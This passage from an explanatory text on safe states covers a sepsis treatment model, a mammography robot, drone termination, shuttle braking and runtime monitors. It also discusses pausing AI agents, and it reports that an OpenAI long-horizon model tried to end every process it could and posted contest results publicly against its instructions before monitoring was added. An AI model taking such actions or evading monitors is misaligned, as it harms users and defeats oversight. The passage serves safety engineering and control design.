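| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 L of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

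*Blood pressure is the mean arterial pressure in mm Hg. Doctors have traditionally aimed for more than 65.*

No sharp line separates low blood pressure from normal, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The model chose the hazardous dose less often than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions (2.2%) and the model recommended 20,079.

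The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that matched one of the scenarios. They chose this penalty by trial and error. The retrained model recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors had made. It also suggested low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that would otherwise have gone untreated.

The gain is modest, even on a favourable test that counted exactly the decisions penalised in training. A penalty discourages a decision but does not rule it out, and the retrained model still recommended 88 hazardous doses for every 100 hazardous ones the doctors gave.

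Festor and colleagues conclude that the added safety did not substantially reduce performance. Their estimate of the policy's value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. But the new score includes the penalties, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable. All three scores come from old records, and no patient received treatment on the model's advice.

The high rates for doctors in scenarios A and C also raise doubts about the definitions. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients whose organs were working fairly well, perhaps judging that those patients could tolerate it. Some patients were probably at the end of life, and their doctors may have stopped active treatment on purpose. In STPA terms, the context of the unsafe control action is incomplete. "No treatment at a pressure below 55" is a hazard for most patients, but the records don't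 always show which ones.

### Why "no recommendation" is not neutral

Festor and colleagues distinguish between constraints that inhibit an action, to keep a system out of an unsafe state, and constraints that correct a state that is already unsafe. A filter on the model's output could inhibit the overdoses in scenarios B and D. Blocking the output could not resolve A and C, where the hazard is that the patient gets too little. The patient would still get nothing if the software blocked the advice "give nothing" and showed an empty field.

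The delay can be fatal. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) reports hospital mortality of over 40% for septic shock, the stage of sepsis at which fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure.

A clinician who relies on the tool may also react more slowly without it than one who never had it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 patients a year in one hospital develop low blood pressure that needs treatment. Before the hospital bought the tool, doctors treated 950 of them within an hour. With the tool, they treat 980. After two years they have got used to its prompts, and without them they treat only 850 within an hour. Switching the tool off then means that 150 patients a year are not treated within an hour, three times as many as before the hospital bought it.

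An empty field is also ambiguous, because a doctor could read it as "no change needed", "the software is unsure" or "the software has crashed". Leaving the last suggestion on the screen is no better, since it may be four hours old and the patient may have deteriorated in the meantime.

*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* (2026) recommends systems that can abstain and answer "I don't know". That is sensible as long as somebody takes over. For a tool like the AI Clinician, the safe state could be:

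- The screen shows that the tool is giving no advice, and why.
- Infusions that are already running continue at their current rate until a clinician changes them.
- An alarm calls a named doctor, who must set the doses within 10 minutes.
- If nobody responds, the alarm goes to a second doctor.

The second condition matters because some vasopressors wear off within minutes, so an automatic stop could make the blood pressure collapse. This is only a temporary measure. A patient who has high blood pressure and is already getting the maximum dose is in scenario B, where the alarm must call for an immediate response.

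The fallback depends on doctors who can still work out a dose themselves. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) argues that they need this judgement even while the tool is working, because unusual advice may be either an improvement on normal practice or a mistake. The hospital should therefore have its doctors practise without the tool so that they can take over when it stops.

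### A robot that holds a patient

Radiographers cannot hold a patient in position during a breast X-ray because of the radiation, so screening is difficult for people with little upper-body strength. MammoBot, a research prototype, supports such patients with two robot arms. If the arms let go at the wrong moment, the patient may fall.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, worked with radiographers, engineers and patient representatives to map the examination from starting the robot to releasing the patient. They then applied SHARD, a method that uses five guide words to ask what would happen if a step did not take place, took place when it shouldn't, came too early, came too late, or used a wrong value. Finally, they used STPA to analyse the actions of the people involved and found 35 unsafe control actions. For example,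 the radiographer may trigger the X-ray before the patient is still, or the patient may move away before the robot's arms have returned to rest.

Many of the hazards involved bad timing or a misread state rather than a broken part. Stefanakos and colleagues rated each deviation as high, medium, low or a mere annoyance, and the ratings for stopping and releasing differ sharply:

| Step | Fails to happen when needed | Happens when it should not |
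|---|---|---|
| The arms stop moving | High: the arms keep moving although somebody has asked them to stop | Low: the examination is interrupted |
| The arms release the patient | Annoyance: the patient stays in position for longer than necessary | High: the patient loses support and may lose balance |

It should therefore be easy to stop the arms and hard to trigger a release. The refined requirements let a patient or radiographer stop the arms with a spoken command, which no other function may override. Releasing the patient takes more than one confirmation.

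The robot has a protective stop, which prevents movement while the system continues to monitor the patient, and an emergency stop, which disables the motors at once. Designers of such a robot have to find out whether an arm without power locks in place or sinks under the patient's weight, because if it sinks, an emergency stop also releases the patient.

Two of the requirements seem to conflict with the ratings. One requires the arms to become less rigid as soon as the system detects discomfort. The other requires the robot to enter a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" after any fault or interruption, before anybody intervenes. Less rigid arms are more comfortable, but a patient who is leaning on them may need the support they have just lost. The safety of this posture depends on how much weight the robot can still support in it, which the requirement should specify.

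The order of actions could then depend on what has gone wrong. The following rules are one way to combine the ratings and requirements:

| Situation | What the arms do first | When they may withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| The patient says "stop" during a movement | Halt and keep carrying her weight | When a carer is holding her |
| The patient moves just before the X-ray | Halt, with the X-ray locked | Not yet; the radiographer checks her position and resumes |
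| An arm presses too hard | Reduce the force to a set limit, with the other arm still supporting her | When a carer is holding her |
| The last image is complete | Hold until she is stable, then soften | When a carer is holding her |

A robot arm should usually halt first and withdraw only after someone else has taken the weight it is holding. The exception is an arm that is itself hurting the patient, because holding still would prolong the injury.

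The ratings are expert judgements about a planned procedure, not results from a clinic. "Annoyance" also understates how serious some late releases can be. A patient who cannot free herself needs to get out quickly if she becomes ill or the fire alarm goes off. The robot should have a release that a carer can operate by hand, even without power.

### Continuing, returning, landing or ending a flight

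European drone rules use the SORA risk assessment method, which ranks situations by how much control the operator still has. *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, reproduces the terms from version 2.0 of the method. The planned flight takes place in the "flight geography". A "contingency volume" surrounds this area, and a risk buffer lies beyond it. The operator has lost control if a contingency procedure cannot handle the situation, if the outcome depends largely on luck, or if there is grave and imminent danger of deaths. An emergency response plan is then supposed to limit the consequences. Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules for unmanned aircraft* (2026) reports that the June 2026 revision introduced version 2.5.

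A drone normally continues its flight. Returning to base and landing at a prepared site are natural contingency procedures, since the operator still decides where the drone goes. Ending the flight is the last resort. In a 2021 proposal on flight termination systems, which bring a drone down deliberately, EASA describes termination as an emergency measure and not a standard contingency measure (reprinted in sUAS News: *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01*, 2021).

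Whether returning is better than landing depends on the flight. Take a fictional drone that carries blood samples between two hospitals and uses a learned camera detector to find clear landing spots. One motor is overheating and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each minute, which would make the drone fall. A fall injures somebody in 1 of 100 cases over streets and in 1 of 10,000 over the river. With these invented figures, the risks are:

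| Option | Calculation | Injuries per million |
|---|---|---|
| Continue for 4 minutes over streets | 4 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 | 40 |
| Return for 10 minutes over the river | 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 | 1 |
| Land in a park 1 minute away over streets | 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, plus 20 for hitting somebody on landing | 30 |
| End the flight now over a street | 1/100 | 10,000 |

Returning is the safest option even though it takes the longest. But if the battery lasts only 6 more minutes, the drone will certainly come down in the river on the way back. The risk of returning then rises to about 100 in a million, so landing in the park is better.

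The order changes again if the camera has failed as well, because the landing's risk of 20 in a million assumes that the learned detector recognises people on the grass. Without the camera, the drone would have to land without detecting people, at a risk of perhaps 500 in a million. Coming down in the river is then the better choice, because it doesn't depend on the detector. More generally, a contingency procedure for the failure of a component should not rely on that component.

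Ending the flight is right when nobody can steer the drone. If this drone stopped responding over the river and headed for the town, bringing it down at once would carry a risk of 100 in a million, compared with 10,000 in a million if it were left to come down somewhere among the streets.

A drone keeps moving after its flight is terminated, and EASA warned in the proposal that operators should not assume the drone will crash within the operational volume. From a height of 100 m, a drone with its motors off takes about 4.5 seconds to fall, if air resistance is negligible. At a horizontal speed of 15 m/s, it travels another 68 m in that time. A parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s makes the impact gentler but keeps it in the air for 20 seconds, and a wind of 8 m/s would carry it 160 m. The buffer has to be large enough to cover these distances.

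The proposal accepts termination as a means of containment if the chance that the drone leaves the buffer is low enough to meet the overall safety target. In a comment to EASA, the manufacturer Safran cites a baseline of one loss of control per 100 flight hours for one of the lower risk classes. Suppose that half of these drones head out of their area and that termination fails once in 100 attempts. The result is

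1/100 × 1/2 × 1/100 = one escape in 20,000 flight hours

The last factor assumes that termination fails independently of whatever caused the loss of control. A shared battery or radio link would make the true rate higher.

### Pausing an AI agent, revoking its access and undoing its work

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands and changing files on a company's network. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) defines loss of control over agents inside an AI company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, being able to halt an agent is not enough to keep control of it.

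One of their hazards is that other systems have come to depend on the agent in a way that prevents a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state. They write constraints for each hazard at three levels. For this one, they are roughly:

1. The company must not create such dependencies.
2. If it has created one, it must detect this and restore the ability to shut down before the agent continues with safety-relevant work.
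3. If losses have occurred, it must isolate the agent by other means, such as cutting its network connection, then repair the damage and redesign the system.

The shuttle's constraints cover only the first two levels. The third is particularly useful for agents, because an agent's changes remain in place after it stops.

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop from one payment provider to another. It has switched off the old provider and is about to switch on the new one when a monitor raises an alarm. The shop takes 30 orders a minute, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to understand the situation.

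| Response | What it achieves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | It starts nothing new, and an engineer can inspect its work | The shop has no payment provider for 20 minutes and loses 600 orders; jobs that the agent started elsewhere may continue |
| Revoke its access | It can change nothing more, even if the pause fails | The same 600 orders are lost, and the agent cannot help with repairs; other programs that use the same password may stop |
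| Undo its work | The old provider is back | Restoring an hour-old copy of the whole database would erase 1,800 orders; reversing only the one change would not |

Letting the agent finish would take 10 seconds and lose the shop five orders, but this is hard to justify if the alarm suggests that the agent's work is harmful. It is better to rearrange the steps beforehand. If the agent must switch on the new provider before it switches off the old one, the shop can take payments wherever the agent stops. The shuttle's rule for entering the tram crossing works similarly.

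A sensible default is to pause the agent first, because a pause is quick and easy to reverse. If the agent keeps acting despite the pause, or its next action could do serious harm, the company should revoke its access at once. The company should undo the agent's changes only after an engineer knows what they are and who has since built on them.

### OpenAI's suspension of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Some OpenAI staff had been using the model under monitoring when it took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not revealed.

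Before restoring it, OpenAI made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, after which the user decides whether to continue. It also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access under continued monitoring, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

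These conditions are weaker than the European rule for automated vehicles, which requires the cause of a stop to be gone before the vehicle moves again. OpenAI could not show that the cause was gone, because nobody can find and replace the part of a model that produces an unwanted action. Restoring access in small steps is a reasonable substitute, provided the company can suspend it again. But the evidence is thin, because OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay and tested only kinds of failure it already knew about. OpenAI also notes that the model may not attempt the same action on each replay.

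The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to end every process it was allowed to end in its computing environment, but the command timed out and did nothing. An analyst using STPA would rate the command by the worst it could have done, which depends on what else was running there.

Suspension was a fairly safe state in this case because few people used the model and, as far as OpenAI reports, no essential service depended on it. Switching off a model is much harder once a company's payroll or security monitoring relies on it.

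### What a stop cannot undo

Stopping a system cannot always undo what it has already done, as one of the incidents shows. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results for a public programming contest only to an internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

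The harm here was probably slight, but the same would have happened with a password or a patient's file. Carlucci and colleagues' constraint for an agent with excessive permissions requires the company to repair all changes the agent made using those permissions, for instance by deleting accounts it created. This works for changes, but once somebody has read a secret, the company can only limit the damage.

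| Action | What a stop prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a patient fluid | Further fluid | The fluid already in the body |
| Taking an X-ray | Further radiation | The dose received so far |
| Releasing a patient | Further movement of the arms | A patient who may already be falling |
| Cutting a drone's motors | Powered flight | The fall, and the drift on the way down |
| Sending a message or publishing a file | Further messages | Every copy that somebody has read or saved |
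| Deleting data without a backup | Further deletions | The loss |

When stopping a system cannot undo its actions, the safeguard has to come before the action. Suppose an agent sends 20 emails a minute and a monitor needs 3 minutes to detect a problem and stop it. By then, 60 emails have gone out. If the mail server holds every message for 5 minutes, none of them leaves the company.

Delaying a message can also cause harm. A five-minute delay does not matter for a newsletter, but it could kill a patient if the message warns that her blood pressure has collapsed. The company therefore has to decide, for each kind of message, whether sending a wrong one is worse than holding back a correct one.

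## Checking in operation whether the system is still in a safe state

A safeguard that must act before harm occurs needs a test that a machine can run many times a second. SC-1 requires the shuttle to stay at least its stopping distance away from people and objects in its path. To turn this into such a test, someone still has to decide which measurements represent "path" and "distance", and which results count as a violation.

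Gleirscher and Kugele turn a verbal description of a state into a test in two steps. They first reduce continuous signals to discrete variables, such as the vehicle's speed. They then combine these into predicates, statements that are true or false for given sensor values. For example, a predicate for leaving a tunnel combines speed, location and map. For the shuttle, "person in path" could combine the detectors' outputs with the steering angle, and "too close" could combine the gap with the speed. Both predicates describe the planner's estimate of the shuttle's state, which may differ from the true state.

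### Safe sets and invariant sets

For a person standing in the shuttle's path, two numbers describe the state *x*: the gap *d* and the speed *v*. Control engineers define a safe set *C* as all states in which some function *h* is not negative:

*C* = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0}

The simplest choice is *h* = *d*, so that the shuttle counts as safe until it touches somebody. This is a poor test because a shuttle travelling at 25 km/h towards a person 1 m away would pass it, even though no command could prevent the collision. A useful safe set must also be invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system in it.

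Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a way to construct such a set. The engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and calculates for each state the smallest gap that would occur if the system began the manoeuvre at once. States where this gap is not negative belong to the set. For a shuttle that brakes at *b* = 3 m/s², ignoring its reaction time for now,

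*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

At 25 km/h, *h* is the gap minus 8.0 m. If the shuttle is in this set, full braking keeps it there. The set is somewhat conservative because it excludes states from which the shuttle could avoid a collision only by swerving.

### Barrier functions

A controller that used only this test could drive on until *h* reached zero and then brake at full force, which would throw standing passengers off their feet (H-3). A control barrier function prevents this by limiting how fast *h* may fall:

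rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and rises with *h*. Far from the boundary, *h* can fall quickly, but at the boundary it must not fall at all. Ames and colleagues show that, under mild smoothness conditions, a controller that always satisfies this inequality never leaves the safe set.

For the shuttle, the gap shrinks at speed *v*, so with acceleration *a* the value of *h* changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*). If α(*h*) is simply *h* per second, the inequality becomes

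*a* ≤ *b*(*h*/*v* − 1)

At 25 km/h this gives:

| Gap to the person | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12.0 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| 15 m | 7.0 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 11.5 m | 3.5 m | −1.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 8.0 m | 0 | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

A safety filter applies this limit to the planner's commands and changes them as little as possible. If the planner commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at a gap of 15 m, the filter reduces it to zero. The filter leaves the command unchanged if the planner is already braking hard enough.

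Ames and colleagues also show that such a controller returns a system to the safe set if noise has pushed it out. But this requires a command that increases *h*, and the shuttle has none, because full braking only keeps *h* constant. If a child runs out 6 m ahead of a shuttle doing 25 km/h, the filter can reduce the force of the impact but cannot return the shuttle to the safe set.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

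Another arrangement, called a simplex architecture, leaves the planner's commands unchanged but takes control away from the planner when necessary. It has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple, verified controller, and a switch between them. The switch must hand over control while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If the shuttle's switch runs every 0.1 s, it has to allow for the 0.7 m that the shuttle travels between checks.

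The proof covers only the switch and the simple controller, so the team can retrain or replace the planner without repeating the proof.

The shuttle's fallback function looks similar but activates only when the planner or a detector reports a problem. To work as a simplex architecture, it would have to calculate *h* itself, preferably from the lidar and the wheel speed. This would catch cases where the planner fails to respond to a pedestrian whom the lidar has detected. But when both detectors miss the woman at the crossing, the calculated *h* is large and the verified controller does not take over.

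### The stopping distance and the error of the estimate

With a reaction time *t* of 0.5 s, the shuttle needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

to stop. On a dry road that gives the 11.5 m used so far. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 2 m/s², it is 3.5 + 12.1, or about 15.5 m. If the software assumes a dry road when the road is wet, the shuttle starts to brake 4 m too late and hits the person at about 14 km/h. To stop within 11.5 m on the wet road, it would have to slow to 21 km/h beforehand.

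The software has only the detector's estimate of the gap, which was assumed earlier to be off by up to 1 m. The shuttle must therefore brake when the detector reports a gap of 12.5 m on a dry road or 16.5 m on a wet one.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) covers the general case. The controller receives an estimate of the state, for instance from camera images, with an error no larger than a known bound ε. The method tightens the barrier condition by an amount that grows with ε and with the size of the command, so that the condition holds for every true state compatible with the estimate. As ε approaches zero, the tightened condition reduces to the ordinary one. The method was demonstrated on a simulated Segway.

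The theorem assumes a known maximum position error, ε, but a learned detector outputs a position without such a bound. Testing the detector produces a range of observed errors but no guaranteed maximum. Even 3,000 independent encounters with no error above 1 m would show only that larger errors are probably rarer than 1 in 1,000, whereas the theorem requires that they never occur. If the detector once places a person 4 m too far away, the shuttle starts braking at a true gap of 8.5 m and hits the person at about 15 km/h.

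A 4 m margin would cover that error, but the vehicle would brake earlier and more often. A margin doesn't help when the system misses a person entirely, because there is no estimate to add it to. Dean and colleagues also assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely. This assumption fails on an ordinary street, where a van with a child completely hidden behind it can produce the same image as a van with no one behind it.

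### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal definition of safe distance in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aim for a car that never *causes* an accident rather than for absolute safety, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it.

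For one car behind another, they take the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

*d*ₘᵢₙ = *v*ᵣ*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*ᵣ + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it can rely on, and *B* is the hardest braking of the front car.

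With a stationary front car and no acceleration, this formula is the same as the shuttle's own. If the shuttle follows a bus at 25 km/h, with *a* = 1 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², it needs a gap of 9.8 m.

When the distance becomes too short, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the distance is unsafe. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The car starts from a safe distance, and each proper response ends without a collision, with the car either at a safe distance again or at a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised this for motion along a lane in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that no collision occurs.

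RSS also depends on correct perception. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if a car does not detect the vehicle ahead, there is no guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

### The objection about road conditions

Even with perfect detection, the formula needs values for braking, which vary widely. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the consequences of this variation. Intel, which funded the study and employed Weast, was itself using RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye.

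They calculated the distance for two cars travelling at 90 km/h under different assumptions about each car's braking:

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g or more | 0.3 g or less | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1 g | 0.7 to 1 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 0.7 to 1 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g (ice) | 1 g or more | 727.2 m |

*1 g is 9.8 m/s².*

A car that always assumed the last row would be safe but useless on a summer day, while one that assumed the second row would be dangerous on ice. Local conditions also matter, since the front car may brake on a cleared strip while the rear car's tyres are on ice beside it. Slopes, worn brakes and bends reduce braking too. In some cases no following distance is enough. On an icy road through a valley, for example, the front car may slide up the far side and then back down into the car behind.

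Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses because it compares the two cars' final positions. Suppose the shuttle follows a loaded lorry at 25 km/h without accelerating, and the lorry can brake at only 1.5 m/s². Because the shuttle stops in a shorter distance, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the shuttle starts braking later than the lorry, and gets about 0.4 m closer during the first second before its better brakes make up for the delay. The original proof covered only cases where the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Koopman and colleagues added a term for cases where the rear car brakes harder.

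The 2017 paper partly answers the objection about road conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the parameters could differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and that regulators should help to set them. They also acknowledged a trade-off, since normal traffic becomes impossible if a car assumes that the one in front can stop instantly. The formula can therefore accommodate a wet road, provided that the car has information that the road is wet.

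Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small regions, or "micro-ODDs", each with strict limits on braking and other conditions. Engineers can prove a safe distance within each region, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right one. For the shuttle, the regions could be dry roads (11.5 m), wet roads (15.5 m) and wet leaves (about 19.5 m at 1.5 m/s²).

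This helps because it separates a calculation engineers can prove from a judgement they must test, though the judgement is still difficult. A sensible rule for the shuttle would be to start each day in the most cautious region and leave it only on positive evidence, such as a brake test on an empty stretch. Koopman and colleagues likewise suggest braking occasionally to check what the brakes can do, though a test at the station is weak evidence of how well the shuttle will brake on leaves outside the hospital.

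*VLM-CASE* (2026) reports that later methods adapt the RSS parameters to changing conditions but lack a source of knowledge about the surroundings while driving. It proposes using a vision-language model, a learned system that interprets images and text, to supply this knowledge. Such a model may recognise wet leaves that a rain sensor would miss. But its friction estimate has no guaranteed error bound, so the braking term has the same problem as the distance estimate.

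### Monitors for unsuitable conditions and unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can bound a detector's error everywhere, a monitor can still try to recognise when the detector is unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts such monitors into three kinds and illustrates them with a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

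| Monitor | What it checks | Example for the shuttle | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | Whether conditions are within the specified limits | Light rain turns into a downpour | Errors in permitted conditions |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the input resembles the training data | A carnival parade crosses the road | Errors on familiar-looking images |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether this particular model is likely to be wrong | The network's internal activity resembles that of earlier misses | Errors that leave no recognisable trace |

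The last two are easy to confuse. Dario and colleagues stress that a model may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on one much like its training data, so unfamiliarity is only a rough indicator of error. For example, the shuttle's detector might handle the parade well but miss an ordinary pedestrian in a dark coat.

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with a written specification. Position, speed and time of day are easy to measure, but other conditions are harder, and *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that techniques for measuring them remain largely unstandardised. If the shuttle uses its camera to estimate how heavy the rain is, the monitor relies on another learned component. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) suggests tracking how often an automated truck fails to recognise snowfall, because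 a truck that misses heavy snow won't detect that it has left its ODD.

Conditions can also change too slowly for any single image to look odd. Over two years, electric scooters might grow from 1% to 15% of the traffic on the hospital road. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitors that detect such shifts as well as individual anomalies, and for separate checks on sensor data, the flow of data and the model's response time.

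Recent error rates are sobering. *TRIM* (2026) tests monitors that use a network's internal activity over several frames to recognise when a 3D object detector is failing. For the strongest one, the share of false alarms among inputs that needed none was:

| Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

A device that raised alarms at random 95% of the time would also catch 95% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 95%. The monitor is better than that, but far from good enough to be used to stop a vehicle. In a separate comparison, looking at eight frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4% when catching 95% of failures. When catching 99%, every version had a false-alarm rate above 91%. These results cover one family of monitors, and others may do better, but Dietterich cautions that no method can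 guarantee to detect everything new.

A monitor that waits for more data usually raises more reliable alarms, but raises them later. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats out-of-distribution detection as detecting a change in a stream of prediction errors, and measures the average time between false alarms and the worst-case average delay before a real one. At 25 km/h, the shuttle travels 2.8 m during a delay of 0.4 s, and the team has to add that to the stopping distance.

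### Why most alarms are false

A monitor with a much lower error rate can still be a nuisance if danger is rare. Suppose the shuttle's monitor gives a verdict every second and 1 interval in 10,000 is unsafe. The monitor catches 95% of the unsafe intervals and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. In a million intervals, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe (100)** | 95 | 5 |
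| **Safe (999,900)** | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

or about 1 in 106. With the 75.9% false-alarm rate from *TRIM*, it would be about 1 in 8,000.

The shuttle would get an alarm roughly every 100 seconds. If each alarm triggered a fallback stop with the average recovery time of 7.8 minutes, the shuttle would drive only about a sixth of the time. Stopping also carries a risk, which was 7.4 injuries per million stops even in the bus bay. At 36 stops per hour of driving, this is about 270 injuries per million hours, while the team accepted a limit of one. Even with no false alarms, the real ones would stop the shuttle about every three hours, and the risk would still exceed the limit.

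The team could require two alarms in a row, but false alarms often repeat because an odd shadow or an unusual vehicle tends to stay in view for longer than a second. If half of the false alarms last into the next interval, their rate falls only from 1% to 0.5%, and fewer than 1 alarm in 50 is real. If false alarms in successive seconds were independent, the rate would fall to 0.01%, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. The second check also delays the response by another second, or 6.9 m of travel.

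A milder first response is more promising. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which a monitor switches a vehicle to a restricted mode as it approaches the limits of its ODD, before its performance becomes unsafe. The shuttle could slow gently to 10 km/h at the first alarm, which cuts its stopping distance on a dry road to 2.7 m. It would make a fallback stop only if the lidar also reports a problem or the alarm continues. A false alarm would then usually delay the passengers by a few seconds. Slowing every 100 seconds would still be tiresome, and drivers behind might start to overtake in dangerous places, so the team would have to reduce the false alarms as well.

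Alarms that are too unreliable to trigger a stop can still be worth recording. Dietterich recommends defining safety margins around known hazards and counting how often a system enters them, because such near misses can reveal a new kind of failure before anybody gets hurt. For the shuttle, a near miss could be any moment when the gap to a person is less than 1 m longer than the stopping distance. This count would miss another case Dietterich describes, in which a pedestrian notices a car coming and jumps clear, and the car's log records that it kept the required 2 m throughout. Finding such cases requires working out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

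## Defending a safe-state definition in a safety case

All the checks so far compare the shuttle with a definition that its own team wrote. If the definition is wrong, the shuttle can pass every check and still stop where it does harm. The team therefore has to use the safety case to defend the definition to outsiders, such as the approval authority and the fire service.

### Goals, evidence and context

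Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim stands at the top, and the diagram divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. GSN has its own names for the parts:

| Part | What it contains | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, which is either true or false | The shuttle stops within 11.5 m on a dry road |
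| Strategy | The way in which a goal divides into smaller goals | Argue separately for each kind of fault |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The log of 500 test stops |
| Context | Information that readers need to interpret a goal | The route map of the 3 km loop |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument takes as true | Pedestrians walk at no more than 2 m/s |
| Justification | The reason for a choice in the argument | Why the team tested at 25 km/h |

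One kind of arrow links a goal to whatever supports it. Another attaches context, assumptions and justifications, which need no support of their own. Context applies to the goal it is attached to and to every goal below that one.

*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) gives a published example. Its top goal is that the automated driving system is acceptably safe to operate. To support this goal, it applies a quantitative risk norm, which lists the highest acceptable frequencies for losses of different severity. The two subgoals are that the system statistically meets the norm and that the norm covers every kind of loss event possible in the ODD.

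To show that the system meets the norm, Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue that the vehicle has a reliable model of its surroundings and its own abilities. It uses estimated accident probabilities to constrain its driving, for example by allowing for an animal that might run out. The models behind those estimates must be valid in the ODD, and the vehicle must stay within it. The fragment contains no solutions yet, and they mark many of the lowest goals as open research questions, including whether machine-learning-based perception can reliably report its own uncertainty.

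### A definition that nobody has to defend

The risk norm appears in that fragment as context. The goals below it are to show that the vehicle meets the norm and that the norm covers every kind of loss event, but no goal is to show that the frequencies in the norm are acceptable. Gyllenhammar and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of acceptable safety open, which is reasonable in a paper about method but would be a serious gap in a case submitted for approval. A company could make every limit ten times as lenient, which would make the goals easier to meet without changing the diagram.

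A first draft for the fictional shuttle could contain the same gap:

- G1: The shuttle is in a safe state after every fallback stop.
  - Context: "Safe state" means standing still in the lane or on the shoulder with the parking brake on.
  - Strategy: Argue separately for each fault that triggers a stop.
    - G2: After a camera fault, the shuttle reaches a safe state.
      - Solution: 500 test stops with the camera disconnected, all successful.
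    - G3: After a lidar fault, the shuttle reaches a safe state.
      - Solution: 500 test stops with the lidar disconnected, all successful.

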